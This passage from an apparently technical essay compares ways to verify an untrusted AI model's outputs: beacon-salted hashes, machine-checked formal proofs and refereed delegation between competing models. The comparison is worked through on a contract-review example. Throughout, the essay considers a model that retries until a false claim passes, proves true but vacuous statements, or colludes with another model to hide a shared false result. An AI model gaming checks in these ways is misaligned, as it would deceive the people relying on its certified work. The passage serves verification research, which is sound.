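Beacons work best for protocols with one challenge. A GKR proof for a circuit with 100 layers of a million gates has about 4,000 rounds, which would take almost three days at one pulse a minute.

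### Publishing the hash key late

For a protocol with many rounds, the developer can use the beacon once and generate the remaining challenges with a hash function. The beacon's pulse serves as the function's key, or salt, and the prover then writes the whole certificate alone. As shown earlier, a salt newer than the model and its files makes most stored preparation useless. Any further benefit of a late key depends on what else the prover had to fix before the key was published.

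| Fixed before the key appears | What the prover can still choose | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The claim and all its messages | Adaptive soundness, with an error small enough to allow for retries |
| The model and the claim | All its messages | Non-adaptive soundness, with the same allowance for retries |
| The model, the claim and the first message | Only later messages | With one challenge, only the soundness of the live protocol |

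Publishing a hash of the weights shows that the model existed before the key, but the model's notes and tools matter too. An agent with internet access can start working on the key as soon as it is public.

Fixing the claim early prevents the prover from choosing a false claim to suit the key. If the claim is about a program, the program must also be fixed early. Even then, some published attacks on GKR would work, because their circuits don't depend on the particular hash function.

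The prover can keep retrying until it has fixed its first message. A late key also gives no protection against a prover that can break the mathematics behind the commitments.

A 512-bit pulse is long enough to salt SHA-256, but the provably safe hash functions need far longer keys. Stretching a pulse to that length requires a further assumption about the stretching function.

### Formal proofs that a program can check

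The checker reads every step of a formal proof, so the prover has no challenges to predict, and even the ability to break every hash function would not help it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this checking makes proofs one of the best uses for language models. A model can write nonsense without harm, because a small, verified program rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

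Until recently, such proofs were hard to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, that covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on large numbers of generated inputs. Like spot checks, these tests can miss errors in inputs that nobody tried. Claude turned the tests into theorems about every input below a certain size, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

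EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and they don't show that a library computes the right result. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines.

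Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. To know that the theorem is true, a person has to read only the short formal statement and the definitions it uses, provided that the checker is correct and the proof rests on no extra axioms.

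For software, the statement is much harder to get right. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written proofs of code:

- Did the checker accept the proof?
- Does the proven property refer to the intended specification at all?
- Does that specification express what people wanted?

A condition that is true of every number could pass the first two tests yet guarantee nothing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck, now that proofs are easy to produce.

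Experience with proof systems supports this view. The company Succinct used Claude to verify a protocol, and reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that preparing the definitions and theorem statements for human audit took more human effort than anything else. Staff spent most of that time making Claude's definitions readable. A separate project verified core parts of Succinct's SP1 Hypercube in Lean. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found that the project established strong properties for those parts, but also described gaps found later.

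If an untrusted model writes both the formal statement and the proof, it can prove something true but useless. The verifier therefore has to write the statement or read it carefully. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement for a question such as whether a clause is fair.

### Making provers check each other

In *refereed delegation*, a client gives the same computation to several servers. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows that the client can find the right result as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

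If two servers start from the same state and report different results, their computations must diverge at some first step. The servers commit to their intermediate states, and the client finds that step by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, as in debate. The client then recomputes that step itself. The disagreement determines where the client looks, so a server gains nothing by predicting which step the client will check. This version needs a collision-resistant hash function. For highly parallel computations, there is also a one-round protocol that is statistically sound.

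*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Verde's referee compares up to 100 hashes at a time, so three exchanges can locate one training step in a million. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the providers differ, and recomputes only that operation. The referee uses about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

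Honest providers must get exactly the same numbers, but they normally don't, because computers round after each addition. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which differs between graphics cards. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. It made training a billion-parameter model 67% slower on an A100 card and almost five times slower on the older T4. The library works only if each provider uses a single card.

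They put the total computation, including the duplicate work, at less than ten times the original, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. Newer proof systems such as Sable have since narrowed that gap considerably.

If all the providers report the same false result, the client sees no dispute and accepts it. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude or share a fault, for example because they use the same data center. Two copies of one AI model carry a similar risk.

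Competing provers can also reduce the number of human judgements needed. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a verifier who must choose the better of two models when checking a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. Both provers report what they claim are the true values for a set of cases. If the reports differ, the verifier checks one disputed value and relies on the prover that got it right. One check is enough even when the models are almost equally good, whereas with a single prover the verifier would have to check nearly every case.

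However, the honest prover may need exponential time to reach this accuracy. The argument for this limit relies partly on the hardness of 3-SAT. The algorithms of October 2026 don't remove this limit, because they are still far from running in polynomial time.

### One request under each remedy

Suppose a reader wants a certificate that fewer than 1% of a model's 10,000 answers about a contract are wrong, and accepts a 1% risk of being fooled. The reader trusts a lawyer to judge the answers, and each one takes the lawyer a minute.

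With a live draw or a beacon, the lawyer has to check 460 answers. The beacon also lets later readers confirm the draw.

With a late salt, the model chooses its list after seeing the salt. If the model has an hour and can make a billion attempts a second, the lawyer has to check about 2,850 answers to keep the risk at 1%. If the model had to commit to its list before the salt appeared, this would become the beacon procedure.

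A formal proof isn't available for legal opinions. If the 10,000 outputs were programs, a single statement that none of them crashes might cover them all. But if each program needed its own statement, and reading one took a minute, reading them all would take a person 167 hours, the same time the lawyer needs to check every answer.

Two models can each send a verdict on every answer, and the lawyer then settles one disagreement between them. If one model's verdicts are all correct, this method exposes a wrong answer even when there is only one. Checking 460 answers would miss a single wrong answer about 95% of the time.

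| Remedy | Messages | Human checking | What the reader must trust, besides the lawyer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live draw | 3: root, positions, openings | 460 answers, almost 8 hours | The hash tree and the person who draws the positions |
| Beacon | 2, plus a public pulse | 460 answers, almost 8 hours | The hash tree, the beacon and the date of the root |
| Late salt, one-hour deadline | 1, plus a public salt | About 2,850 answers, almost 48 hours | The hash functions, the age of the salt and the limit on attempts |
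| Formal proof, for programs only | 1 | One shared statement | The proof checker and the statement |
| Two models | 2, plus one question to the lawyer | 1 answer, 1 minute | That one model is right about every answer |

The last assumption is unrealistic for legal questions, since even an honest model makes mistakes, and the lawyer might reject the better list because of one error. A safer plan combines two remedies. Both models commit to their verdicts, and the lawyer settles every disagreement. A beacon then selects 460 of the verdicts on which the models agreed, and the lawyer checks those too. With 200 disagreements, the lawyer's work would take 11 hours. If at least 1% of the agreed verdicts were wrong because the models colluded or made the same mistakes, the sample would have a 99% chance of revealing an error.
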